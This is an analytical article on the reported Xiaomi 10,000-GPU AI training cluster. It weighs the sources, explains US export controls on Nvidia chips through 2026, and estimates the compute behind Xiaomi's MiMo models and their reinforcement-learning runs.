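# Xiaomi's reported 10,000-GPU cluster for training large AI models

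## What was reported in December 2024

Xiaomi is a Chinese company that makes smartphones, household devices and, since 2024, electric cars. It ranked third in the world in phone shipments in 2024, with a 13.8% share, according to Canalys figures in its annual results announcement, *截至2024年12月31日止年度之全年業績公告*. On 26 December 2024 the Chinese outlet Jiemian News, citing unnamed insiders, reported that Xiaomi was building a cluster of about 10,000 GPUs for its large AI models, and that its founder and chief executive, Lei Jun, had a leading role. Xiaomi did not comment. Until then it had mostly released small models, some small enough to run on a phone, so a cluster of that size would have meant a change of direction.

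### GPUs, clusters and pre-training

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, and AI developers use GPUs to train and run their models. Chinese reports usually call each GPU a "card". A cluster is a large number of GPUs connected by a fast network so that they can work on one training job.

A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only parts of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, it predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the predictions closer to the right answers.

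No single GPU has enough memory to train a model as large as Xiaomi's later *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, which has 1.02 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters fill about two terabytes. 袁 (2024), in *通信行业周报 2024 年第 52 周*, a weekly note from the broker Guosen Securities, lists 192 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's B200, a high-end AI chip, so just holding the model would take eleven of them. Training needs several times more memory because the program also stores a correction for each parameter and usually a running record of past corrections.

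Time is the larger constraint. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Many recent models reduce this computation with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, called the active parameters. MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 42 billion active parameters, so each token takes roughly a twenty-fourth of the computation it would if the whole model were used.

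Suppose a developer trains a model with 42 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration:

6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second never reaches that speed in practice. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of its top speed, one such chip would need about 200 years to finish the job. That is 1.75 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Ten thousand chips would finish in a little over a week if utilisation stayed at 40%.

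Because of the network, 10,000 GPUs in scattered server rooms are much less useful for pre-training than 10,000 in one cluster. Each GPU, or group of GPUs, processes its own share of the text, and all of them must combine their corrections before the next step can begin. One slow link delays every GPU, and a failed GPU can stop the job until the operators restart it from the last saved copy.

The Chinese term in the Xiaomi story, 万卡集群 or "10,000-card cluster", names a size class rather than an exact count. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, a paper by Chinese engineers on cloud-based clusters, uses it for a system of 18,432 cards. Those cards were neural processing units, chips built specifically for AI work, rather than GPUs. Much of the engineering went into the problems just described. The team kept the imbalance of load between network links below 10% and halved the time needed to restore a model from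 a saved copy.

### Xiaomi's AI work before the report

Xiaomi began working on AI in 2016. Wang (2024), in *Recruiting a "post-95 genius girl," Lei Jun aims to create miracles*, dates the start to July, citing Lei. By late 2024, more than 3,000 people at the company worked in AI and related fields, including vision, speech and language, for products ranging from phones to cars and robots.

Only some of them worked on large language models. Xiaomi's AI Lab formed a team for these in April 2023 under Luan Jian, who had led the lab's speech-generation group and had earlier worked on speech at Microsoft and Toshiba. The team's first models, called MiLM, came in two sizes. The larger, MiLM-6B, had 6.4 billion parameters. In August 2023, according to 袁, it ranked tenth overall on C-Eval, a Chinese exam-style benchmark, and first among models of similar size.

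The smaller MiLM had 1.3 billion parameters and ran on a phone. Lei said in his 2023 annual speech that in some situations its results came close to those of a 6-billion-parameter model running in the cloud. In the accounts of this claim, he named no tests. He presented light models that run on the user's device as the main direction of Xiaomi's work. When Xiaomi first upgraded its voice assistant, Xiao Ai, with a large model, it combined its own technology with a third party's, according to Pandaily's *Xiaomi Is Building A GPU Cluster and Will Heavily Invest in AI* (2024).

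MiLM passed the Chinese government's filing procedure for large models in May 2024. On 12 November Xiaomi unveiled a second generation, MiLM2, whose models ranged from 0.3 billion parameters to a 30-billion-parameter cloud model. That month the company also set up an AI Platform Department, and by late December the press was reporting that it had recruited Luo Fuli, a developer of DeepSeek-V2. These developments suggest that Xiaomi was giving large models higher priority, which makes the cluster report more plausible but doesn't confirm its numbers.

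### The Jiemian report

Two English articles give the substance of Jiemian's story, though they differ on some points. *Xiaomi accelerates AI push with 10,000-GPU cluster*, by Wu, is Jiemian's own English version, and Pandaily's article of 27 December closely follows the Chinese report.

| Point | Wu | Pandaily |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the cluster | 10,000 GPUs | No number |
| Progress | Under way for several months | Under way for several months |
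| Lei Jun | Key leadership role | Important leadership role |
| Earlier resources | 6,500 GPUs, for a team formed "earlier this year" | 6,500 GPUs when the team formed, in April 2023 |
| Phones matter more than glasses | Lei's view, as an insider relayed it | The insider's own words |
| Xiaomi's response | No comment | No comment |

Pandaily's omission of the 10,000 figure does not put it in doubt, because 袁's Chinese summary of the report includes it in the phrase "GPU 万卡集群" ("10,000-card GPU cluster"). The same summary says Xiaomi is "正在着手搭建" the cluster, which is closer to "setting about building" than to Wu's "constructing". By that wording, the project could have been anywhere from a signed plan to a half-installed cluster, even after several months of work.

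Neither text explains whether Lei approved the budget, chose the suppliers or only pushed for the project. They also don't give the cluster's chip model, supplier, site, cost or completion date. The words "its own" suggest that Xiaomi would own the hardware, though companies also rent clusters for their sole use.

Wu adds, as context that did not come from the insiders, that at least 10,000 GPUs had become a basic requirement for developing leading language models in China. That threshold would make 10,000 an appealing round number for anyone describing the project, inside or outside the company.

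The figure of 6,500 GPUs deserves more suspicion than it has received, because it is large for a new team whose bigger model had 6.4 billion parameters. If Xiaomi trained MiLM-6B on 2 trillion tokens (an assumption), 6,500 chips with a third of the speed in the earlier example would have finished the job in about a day. Perhaps the team planned far bigger models or needed many chips for experiments. Pandaily's phrase "GPU resources" may also have covered cards of mixed quality that the team shared with other work, such as answering Xiao Ai's users. The report does not state that the 6,500 GPUs were in a single cluster.

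### How many sources there were

Jiemian presented the story as an exclusive. Wu cites "insiders" but attributes the remark about phones to a single insider, and Pandaily cites one informed source for both the timetable and Lei's role, so the whole account may come from one person.

Later coverage did not add to that number. TechNode and Pandaily credit Jiemian. TrendForce's *Xiaomi to Scale AI Capabilities with New 10,000-GPU Cluster Investment* takes the story from Economic Daily News, which took it from Jiemian. Some details changed as the story was repeated. TrendForce reports 1,200 research and development staff under Lei in the large-model team, a number that appears in neither Wu nor Pandaily. ETO's *A year of Chinese tech advances* (2025), a digest of Chinese-language technology news, cites EE Times China and describes a "3,000-person LLM development team", apparently counting everyone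 who works on AI at Xiaomi as a language-model developer.

Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, did its own reporting. On 26 December, Zhou (2024) wrote in *Lei Jun launches a fierce attack on AI large models* that Xiaomi had steadily enlarged its computing reserves over the past few months and planned to invest more. This article is the best support for Jiemian's account. Both describe Xiaomi expanding its computing resources over the same period, and they agree on Lei's role, but Zhou doesn't give a GPU count or mention a cluster. The two stories appeared on the same day, so they may share a source.

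Zhou also cites people close to Xiaomi who said the company was cautious about large-scale spending on pre-training and thought light models had advantages over much larger ones in certain tasks. Liang, in *Xiaomi intensifies LLM investment with GPU cluster*, an article for the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, attributes the same opinion to "an individual close to Xiaomi". The wording is nearly identical, as is the accompanying comparison with the phone maker Vivo, so Liang most likely took the remark from Wallstreetcn rather than from a second source. Liang also writes that the news site Guancha asked Xiaomi for confirmation and got no comment. Either Guancha asked separately or Liang mistakenly attributed Jiemian's request to it.

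Caution about pre-training is hard to reconcile with a 10,000-GPU cluster. According to Zhou, that caution explains why Xiaomi had kept its models small until then, and the new spending is a departure from it. But much of the new computing power may have been for something else. Zhou puts Xiaomi's computing capacity for driver-assistance software at 8.1 exaFLOPS (8.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in mid-November 2024, compared with 100 exaFLOPS for Tesla, and cites that gap as a reason for further investment. The capacity figure cannot be converted into a number of GPUs without the chip type and number format, but it does show that Xiaomi was not spending its hardware budget only on language models.

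### Where the accounts differ

The founding date is the easiest disagreement to settle. Wu's "earlier this year" implies that the large-model team was created in 2024. Every other account that dates it says April 2023, and the MiLM models were already on public leaderboards that August. The earlier date means the 6,500-GPU figure is from about twenty months before the report, which undermines Wu's description of a team that "rapidly scaled" within a single year.

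It is less clear who made the remark about phones and glasses. Pandaily quotes the informed source as saying that smartphones are the most crucial AI hardware and that Xiaomi could not possibly fail to go "all-in". In Wu's version, the insider is relaying a point Lei emphasized, while TrendForce attributes the view directly to Lei without mentioning the insider. It is safest to treat the remark as an insider's statement that may or may not reflect what Lei thought. Lei's public statement about large models in 2023 was nearly as strong. He said Xiaomi would "go all out and embrace them firmly".

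It is also unclear from the accounts whether 10,000 was the new total or an addition to the 6,500. LB Select's *Xiaomi's ecosystem surges, Xiaomi rises over 6%, Kingsoft Cloud skyrockets over 40%* (2024) describes an increase from about 6,500 to 10,000, or only some 3,500 new GPUs. Wang writes that Xiaomi "currently" had 6,500 and planned a large cluster, which suggests a separate cluster and a total of perhaps 16,500. Wang's "currently" looks like a mistake, because the other accounts date the 6,500 to the team's founding. Even so, a separate cluster makes somewhat more sense technically. GPUs in one training job wait for the slowest one, so a company has little reason to mix cards it already had in early 2023 with newer, faster ones. Jiemian's own English text is compatible with both readings.

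### The market's reaction and Xiaomi's later statements

Xiaomi's shares rose in Hong Kong on 27 December 2024, the day after the report. LB Select recorded a gain of more than 6% at one point. By 11:06 the price was HK$34.4, up 5%, on turnover of HK$5.5 billion, according to AASTOCKS's *Xiaomi (01810.HK) is starting to build a large-scale computing cluster*. Kingsoft Cloud, which supplies Xiaomi with cloud services, rose far more, and Zhitong Finance's *Kingsoft Cloud (03896) rose over 12% in the morning* (2024) linked the early part of its rise to the cluster story.

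These movements show that investors took the report seriously, but not that it was accurate, since buyers had the same article as everyone else. Investors also had other reasons to buy, as Xiaomi held its annual partner conference in Beijing on 27 December and the news about Luo Fuli was a week old. The stock had already more than doubled that year.

Xiaomi has issued no known confirmation or denial since, and it has not given a location or completion date. In its 2024 results announcement, the first annual results after the report, Xiaomi said it had increased its investment in AI infrastructure and was working on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build products. This is consistent with Jiemian's story, but the business review in the same document does not mention a cluster or give a GPU count. Management attributed the year's rise in research and development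 spending mainly to electric cars and other new businesses.

On the results call of 24 November 2026, almost two years after the report, Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, promised continued investment in AI, chips and robots. He also said that outside developers were using Xiaomi's models more, but gave no figures. *1072亿元，小米集团最新“成绩单”出炉* (杨, 2026), a press account of the results and the call, does not mention a cluster.

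## Which chips Xiaomi could obtain under US export controls

The December 2024 reports on Xiaomi's cluster do not include the chip model or supplier. US export controls narrow the possibilities, but the chips that a Chinese company could lawfully buy changed several times between 2022 and 2026, so much depends on the purchase date. The best Nvidia chip openly sold in China in 2024 had less than a sixth of the peak computing speed of the best one sold there a year earlier.

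### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached both of two thresholds. The first was a computing speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 (312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers) and an exchange rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 far exceeded both.

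The controls applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so Nvidia needed to bring a chip below only one of them. For China it made the A800 and H800, which had the AI computing speed of the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In a large training job, GPUs therefore take longer to combine their corrections, but each GPU does its own arithmetic just as fast.

BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange threshold, so that a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. It also began to measure performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop companies getting round the limit with many small, fast chips. A lower tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more. The rule was due to take effect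 in November, but on 23 October the US government told Nvidia to apply it immediately to the A800 and H800. The H800 had therefore been lawfully on sale in China for about seven months.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits just under the new limits:

148 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 2.9

Nvidia sold the H20 in China without a licence from 2024 until April 2025. The chip's total processing performance is slightly below the threshold in the first part of the lower tier of US export controls, and its performance density is slightly below the threshold in the second part.

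### How the chips compare

The table compares the H800 and H20 with the H200, a later version of the H100 that Chinese companies could not legally import until 2026.

| | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 900 | 900 |

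Ten thousand H20s have about the same peak computing speed as 1,500 H800s, which makes the H20 a poor chip for pre-training. It is much better suited to running a finished model. The GPUs must read all the active parameters from memory to generate each token, so memory bandwidth often limits speed, and the H20 has more bandwidth than the H800. The H20 would also suit the later stages of training, in which a model generates large numbers of answers.

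### What Xiaomi could have held in late 2024

The 6,500 GPUs that Xiaomi reportedly had in April 2023 were most likely A100s, A800s or older models, because the H800 had only just gone on sale. Xiaomi could lawfully keep using them, because the controls restrict sales and transfers and do not require owners to give up chips they already have. It could also have ordered H800s before the October 2023 cut-off and installed them later. But Jiemian's insiders described work that, by December 2024, had been under way for several months, and a company that was cautious about pre-training had little reason to stockpile thousands of expensive chips a year in advance. Buying H800s from another Chinese company after the cut-off would not have been easy, since the licence requirement also covers transfers within China.

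The H20 fits the dates best. In the second half of 2024 it was the most capable Nvidia AI chip that a Chinese company could buy new without a licence, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers. Its low computing speed makes it a less likely choice if Xiaomi wanted the cluster mainly for pre-training, but matters less if the company also meant to run models for its voice assistant and other products. No one has reported that Xiaomi ordered H20s for the cluster, so this is an inference from what was on the market.

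Xiaomi needed no US licence to buy Chinese accelerators at the time, and Huawei's Ascend 910B was the best known. Jiemian's use of "GPU" is slight evidence against Huawei chips, which are neural processing units, though Chinese reports often use such terms loosely. Huawei also competes with Xiaomi in phones and cars, which may have made Xiaomi reluctant to depend on it. Smaller Chinese companies such as Moore Threads and MetaX do make GPUs. In May 2025 BIS warned that using the Ascend 910B and its successors could violate US export controls. Xiaomi buys its main phone chips from the US company Qualcomm, so it has more to lose from a dispute with BIS than a company with no American suppliers.

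Xiaomi could also have rented GPUs abroad. From October 2023, a Chinese-owned data centre needed a licence for restricted chips wherever it was, but a Chinese customer could generally still use such chips remotely in a data centre owned by someone else. This would have given Xiaomi access to Nvidia's newest GPUs. Renting doesn't match the description of Xiaomi building its own cluster, though the company could have done both.

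Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) asserts that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer cited in the article, suggests that the training may have taken place in data centres outside China. The article gives no evidence for individual models and does not mention Xiaomi, so it does not establish which chips the company used.

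### Renting from Kingsoft Cloud

Kingsoft Cloud was the obvious company for Xiaomi to rent from inside China. At the time of the report, Lei Jun chaired Xiaomi, Kingsoft Cloud and Kingsoft Corporation, the software company from which Kingsoft Cloud grew. Xiaomi's *2024 年度報告* (annual report) dates his Kingsoft Cloud position to April 2015. Xiaomi also owned more than a tenth of Kingsoft Cloud's shares.

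These ties make the two companies' dealings unusually visible, because Hong Kong's listing rules require connected companies to have a written agreement for regular business, with an annual cap on its value. Kingsoft Cloud announced a new framework agreement involving Xiaomi on 19 November 2024, according to a Zhitong Finance article published five weeks later. The article also quotes the broker Everbright Securities, which called Kingsoft Cloud the only strategic cloud platform in the Xiaomi and Kingsoft group of companies.

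The timing is suggestive, but such agreements normally run for no more than three years, and the companies have to renew them whether or not demand has risen. The caps limit yearly payments in yuan, and actual spending can fall well short of them. A cap on cloud services may also cover storage and ordinary computing for phones and household devices along with AI training, so even a large increase would not show how many GPUs Xiaomi rented or whether they formed a single cluster.

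The agreements show that Xiaomi buys computing as a service from Kingsoft Cloud, which has the same chairman. Kingsoft Cloud may therefore have owned the cluster and reserved it for Xiaomi. Investors who bid up Kingsoft Cloud's shares on 27 December evidently expected it to receive some of the spending. If Xiaomi had bought the GPUs and run them in its own buildings, Kingsoft Cloud could have lost business. Xiaomi could also have owned the chips and paid Kingsoft Cloud to house and operate them.

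Renting from Kingsoft Cloud would not have given Xiaomi a wider choice of new chips, because Kingsoft Cloud is also a Chinese company and faced the same US rules. Its one possible advantage was older stock, since it could lawfully rent out any H800s it had bought before October 2023 from its own data centres.

### H20 restrictions and the opening to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. The new requirement was based on the chip's memory bandwidth and chip-to-chip bandwidth, which Nvidia had left high. If Xiaomi was filling its cluster with H20s in stages, new deliveries would have stopped then.

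Nvidia applied to resume sales that summer, and the technology site Wccftech reported that US officials had assured the company the licences would come promptly. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had played a significant role in the rise of companies such as DeepSeek. Although he was arguing for a ban, his claim suggests that a Chinese developer such as Xiaomi could do serious work with the chip despite its low speed. Washington began to grant licences in August, while Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying.

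In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. In response, Representative Brian Mast introduced a bill that would have required the government to notify Congress of sales of chips at or above the H20's level (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval*, 2025).

In January 2026, BIS began case-by-case review of license applications for chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. The H200 falls below both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists conditions that include independent testing of the chips in the United States and procedures for the Chinese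 buyer to screen its own customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which collected a 25% tariff on them.

On 19 November 2026 Mast released licence records for Nvidia and its US competitor AMD. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that sellers had asked to supply China with 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Sellers requested 948,950 chips for Alibaba and its subsidiaries, and BIS approved 75,000 of them, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026).

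A licence also did not guarantee delivery. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that BIS had marked them "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

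### China's own limits and the position in December 2026

By then the Chinese government had become as much of an obstacle as the US government. Chinese companies had to tell their government how many H200s they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each, according to Moon's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) adds that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

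Nvidia then stopped shipping. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October and had no current plans to ship more. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also puts the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval at around 600,000. If the $2.4 billion covered all those chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales or the estimate is too high.

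The day before Kress spoke, the US government issued rules barring advanced US chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News. So as of early December 2026, a Chinese company that wants more Nvidia computing power has few lawful options beyond hardware already in China and whatever Beijing releases from Hong Kong.

The H200s cannot have been in the cluster that Jiemian described in 2024. Xiaomi is also unlikely to have used them to train MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which it was already running for customers by 30 May 2026, more than two months before the first sizeable deliveries.

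### Xiaomi's status on US lists

On 14 January 2021 the US Defense Department put Xiaomi on a list of companies it considered linked to the Chinese military. The listing would have barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The company sued, and in March a federal judge in Washington blocked the listing during the case. The Defense Department then agreed to drop it, and the court formally set it aside on 25 May 2021.

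That dispute had little effect on Xiaomi's access to GPUs. In December 2024, Xiaomi was not on the Commerce Department's Entity List, the main US export blacklist. The limits on AI chips still applied to it, as they did to every company based in China.

Being on the Defense Department's current list does not rule out a chip licence either. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US approved sales to companies on the list. Press accounts of the records identify Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD as listed companies with approvals, but do not mention Xiaomi as either listed or approved.

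Xiaomi's absence from those records is only weak evidence that it has no licence. The approvals for those four companies total 272,000 chips, which leaves about 608,000 for other buyers. The records also stop at 11 May 2026, and two months later Ferreira (2026) reported another approved buyer in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*. BYD's approval for 4,000 chips shows that a manufacturer could get a licence as well as an internet company, so an application from Xiaomi would not have been unusual.

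### Hardware in Xiaomi's own documents

A 2026 bond prospectus from Xiaomi Communications, one of the group's main subsidiaries, does not mention GPUs in its discussion of business and policy risks. It warns there that the company depends on Qualcomm and other suppliers for system chips, and that trade barriers could cause shortages of key parts. The company earns most of its revenue from phones, so its investors would probably care more about phone components, and the omission is only weak evidence about whether Xiaomi owns a cluster.

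Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) describes a system for running the MiMo models built on SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. SGLang runs on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on Huawei's processors, so its use does not show which chips Xiaomi runs the models on.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) gives the most specific detail, describing a version of the model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on "a single standard 8-GPU commodity node". "Commodity" distinguishes these GPUs from the specialised chips of companies such as Cerebras and Groq, but does not indicate who made them.

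The model's size does not show which eight GPUs Xiaomi used. Xiaomi compressed most of the model's 1.02 trillion parameters to four bits each, which reduces them to a little over 510 gigabytes. Eight H800s have 640 gigabytes of memory, eight H20s have 768 and eight H200s have 1,128, so the model would fit on any of them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs can calculate directly with four-bit numbers, but older GPUs can store numbers in that form and expand them before each calculation. Even if Xiaomi named the eight GPUs, that would only identify the machine that runs the finished model, which the company could have trained on different chips in a different place.

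## The MiMo models and the computing power they reveal

Xiaomi rarely names its hardware, but it publishes the size of its models and the number of tokens it trained them on, which are enough to make a rough estimate of the computation. For its newest models, MiMo-V2.6, it also published the cost of one training stage. No known source ties any MiMo model to the cluster that Jiemian described, so the estimates can only show whether Xiaomi needed a cluster of that size, or could have had one.

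### From MiMo-7B to MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi released MiMo-7B in spring 2025, a few months after Jiemian's report. It had 7 billion parameters, hardly more than MiLM-6B from 2023. According to its technical report, *MiMo* (2025), Xiaomi pre-trained it on about 25 trillion tokens and then used reinforcement learning on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. MiMo-7B beat OpenAI's o1-mini by 4.7 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students.

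The press had linked Luo Fuli with Xiaomi since December 2024, but she first confirmed the move on 12 November 2025, when she wrote on her WeChat feed that she was working at Xiaomi MiMo. *每小时成本超3万美元！沉寂半年后小米罗福莉直播大模型训练过程*, which 中国宁波网 reposted from the Shanghai news site The Paper, describes her career. After a master's degree in computational linguistics at Peking University, she worked on multilingual models at Alibaba. In 2022 she joined High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and later became a researcher at DeepSeek. She now leads the MiMo team. Her post gives no starting date, so it is unclear whether she contributed to MiMo-7B.

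MiMo-V2-Flash followed in December 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active, and Xiaomi pre-trained it on 27 trillion tokens. It has about 44 times as many parameters as MiMo-7B but only about twice as many active ones, so the computation per token roughly doubled.

In March 2026 Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro, which has more than a trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active. Xiaomi had first offered it anonymously to outside developers as "Hunter Alpha". Lei Jun wrote that it ranked eighth in the world on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which is about the same size, came out in April. Xiaomi made it an open-weight model by publishing its trained parameters under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone can download and run them.

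The V2.6 series appeared on 21 September 2026, again with open weights. V2.6-Pro has the same parameter counts as V2.5-Pro, and V2.6-Flash is about the size of V2-Flash. The collection page for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the two models at only 524 billion and 159 billion parameters. This is probably because Xiaomi stores most of the parameters in four bits each, and the site counts each byte, which holds two of them, as one parameter.

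Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that V2.6-Pro scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the highest of any open-weight model at the time. It tied with xAI's Grok 4.7, released the same day, and scored seven points higher than the better of two recent DeepSeek models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52.8, according to 新智元's *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). By early December, after newer releases from other developers, V2.6-Pro no longer led the open-weight models, and there was no sign of a MiMo-V3.

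### What pre-training required

V2-Flash is the easiest case to work through, using the rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (27 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, an H800 would need about 1.7 million hours for this. Ten thousand H800s would finish in seven days. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would take 35 days, and 10,000 of the slower H20s would take 48.

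The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixed training method that does much of the arithmetic on 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. Both the H800 and the H20 can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so the times above would halve if the GPUs reached 40% of the higher peak. They probably did not, because Xiaomi kept some parts of the model at 16 or 32 bits and faster arithmetic does not remove network delays. DeepSeek used a similar method for V3, and its published GPU-hours imply that its GPUs averaged about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak for V2-Flash is therefore reasonable, though perhaps slightly generous.

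The 8-bit method also narrows down which chips Xiaomi could have used. Nvidia's A100 and A800 have no circuits for this kind of 8-bit arithmetic, and neither does Huawei's Ascend 910B. Xiaomi most likely trained V2-Flash on H800s, H20s or newer chips, which means by late 2025 it had access to a good number of GPUs more modern than those it probably held in April 2023.

The table applies the same assumptions to each model for which Xiaomi has given a token count. The V2.6 counts come from the series' technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

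| | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | 10,000 H800s | 2,048 H800s | 10,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 7 billion | 25 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 15 days | 21 days |
| V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 7 days | 35 days | 48 days |
| V2.6-Flash | 15 billion | 48 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 days | 62 days | 84 days |
| V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 30 trillion | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 22 days | 108 days | 148 days |

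Xiaomi could have trained MiMo-7B on the 6,500 GPUs it reportedly had before the cluster. If they were all A100s and all available for the job, training would have taken about 15 days.

The V2.6 rows are less certain. They omit a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning, for which Xiaomi gives no token count, and they may count some work twice. Xiaomi trained V2.6-Flash on 26 trillion tokens of text before adding images and sound. It had also trained V2-Flash on exactly 26 trillion tokens before that model's last stage, so it may have continued training the older model. 新智元 writes that the pre-trained base of the V2.6 series did not change at all from the previous generation. If so, Xiaomi had finished most of V2.6-Pro's pre-training by April 2026.

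Even without any such reuse, the four jobs would take a total of about 220 days on 2,048 H800s, and Xiaomi had roughly 17 months between the releases of MiMo-7B and V2.6. If V2-Pro or V2.5-Pro had a separate pre-training run, the total would be higher but still would not require 10,000 GPUs, so the models do not prove that Xiaomi had them.

Final training runs are only part of what a developer uses its GPUs for, though. Before settling on the design of V2-Flash, Xiaomi trained four versions of a 32-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens each. Together, these took about 8% as much computation as the main run. Developers usually run many more experiments than they publish. They also have reason to want results in one week instead of five, since a team can't build on a model until it is finished. A company with Xiaomi's output could have made good use of 10,000 GPUs without strictly needing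 them.

### The V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs

On 17 September 2026, while the V2.6 models were still in training, Luo published a link to a live page showing the steps completed, tokens processed and money spent for both runs. The technical report later gave more detail, so this is the best-documented part of Xiaomi's training.

Each step began with 1,568 tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each, called rollouts, for a total of 25,088. The training program then reinforced the attempts that did better than the average for their task and discouraged the rest. About two thirds of the tasks involved programming, and the others included office work, web design and computer security. A single rollout could run to more than 100,000 tokens because the model had to read files, use tools and check its own work.

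Xiaomi ran 30 such steps, or about 750,000 rollouts, for each model, in under six days. Franzen puts the cost at about $2.62 million for Pro and $850,000 for Flash, which the technical report rounds to $2.6 million and $0.9 million. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7.

The report also divides up Pro's costs:

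| | Share | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 43.8% | $1.15 million |
| Training on them | 43.5% | $1.14 million |
| Grading them | 12.7% | $0.33 million |

Grading takes a lot of computing power because, for many programming tasks, Xiaomi used another AI model in addition to automatic tests. The model inspected all 16 attempts together, ranked those that had passed, and looked for any that had copied a published solution.

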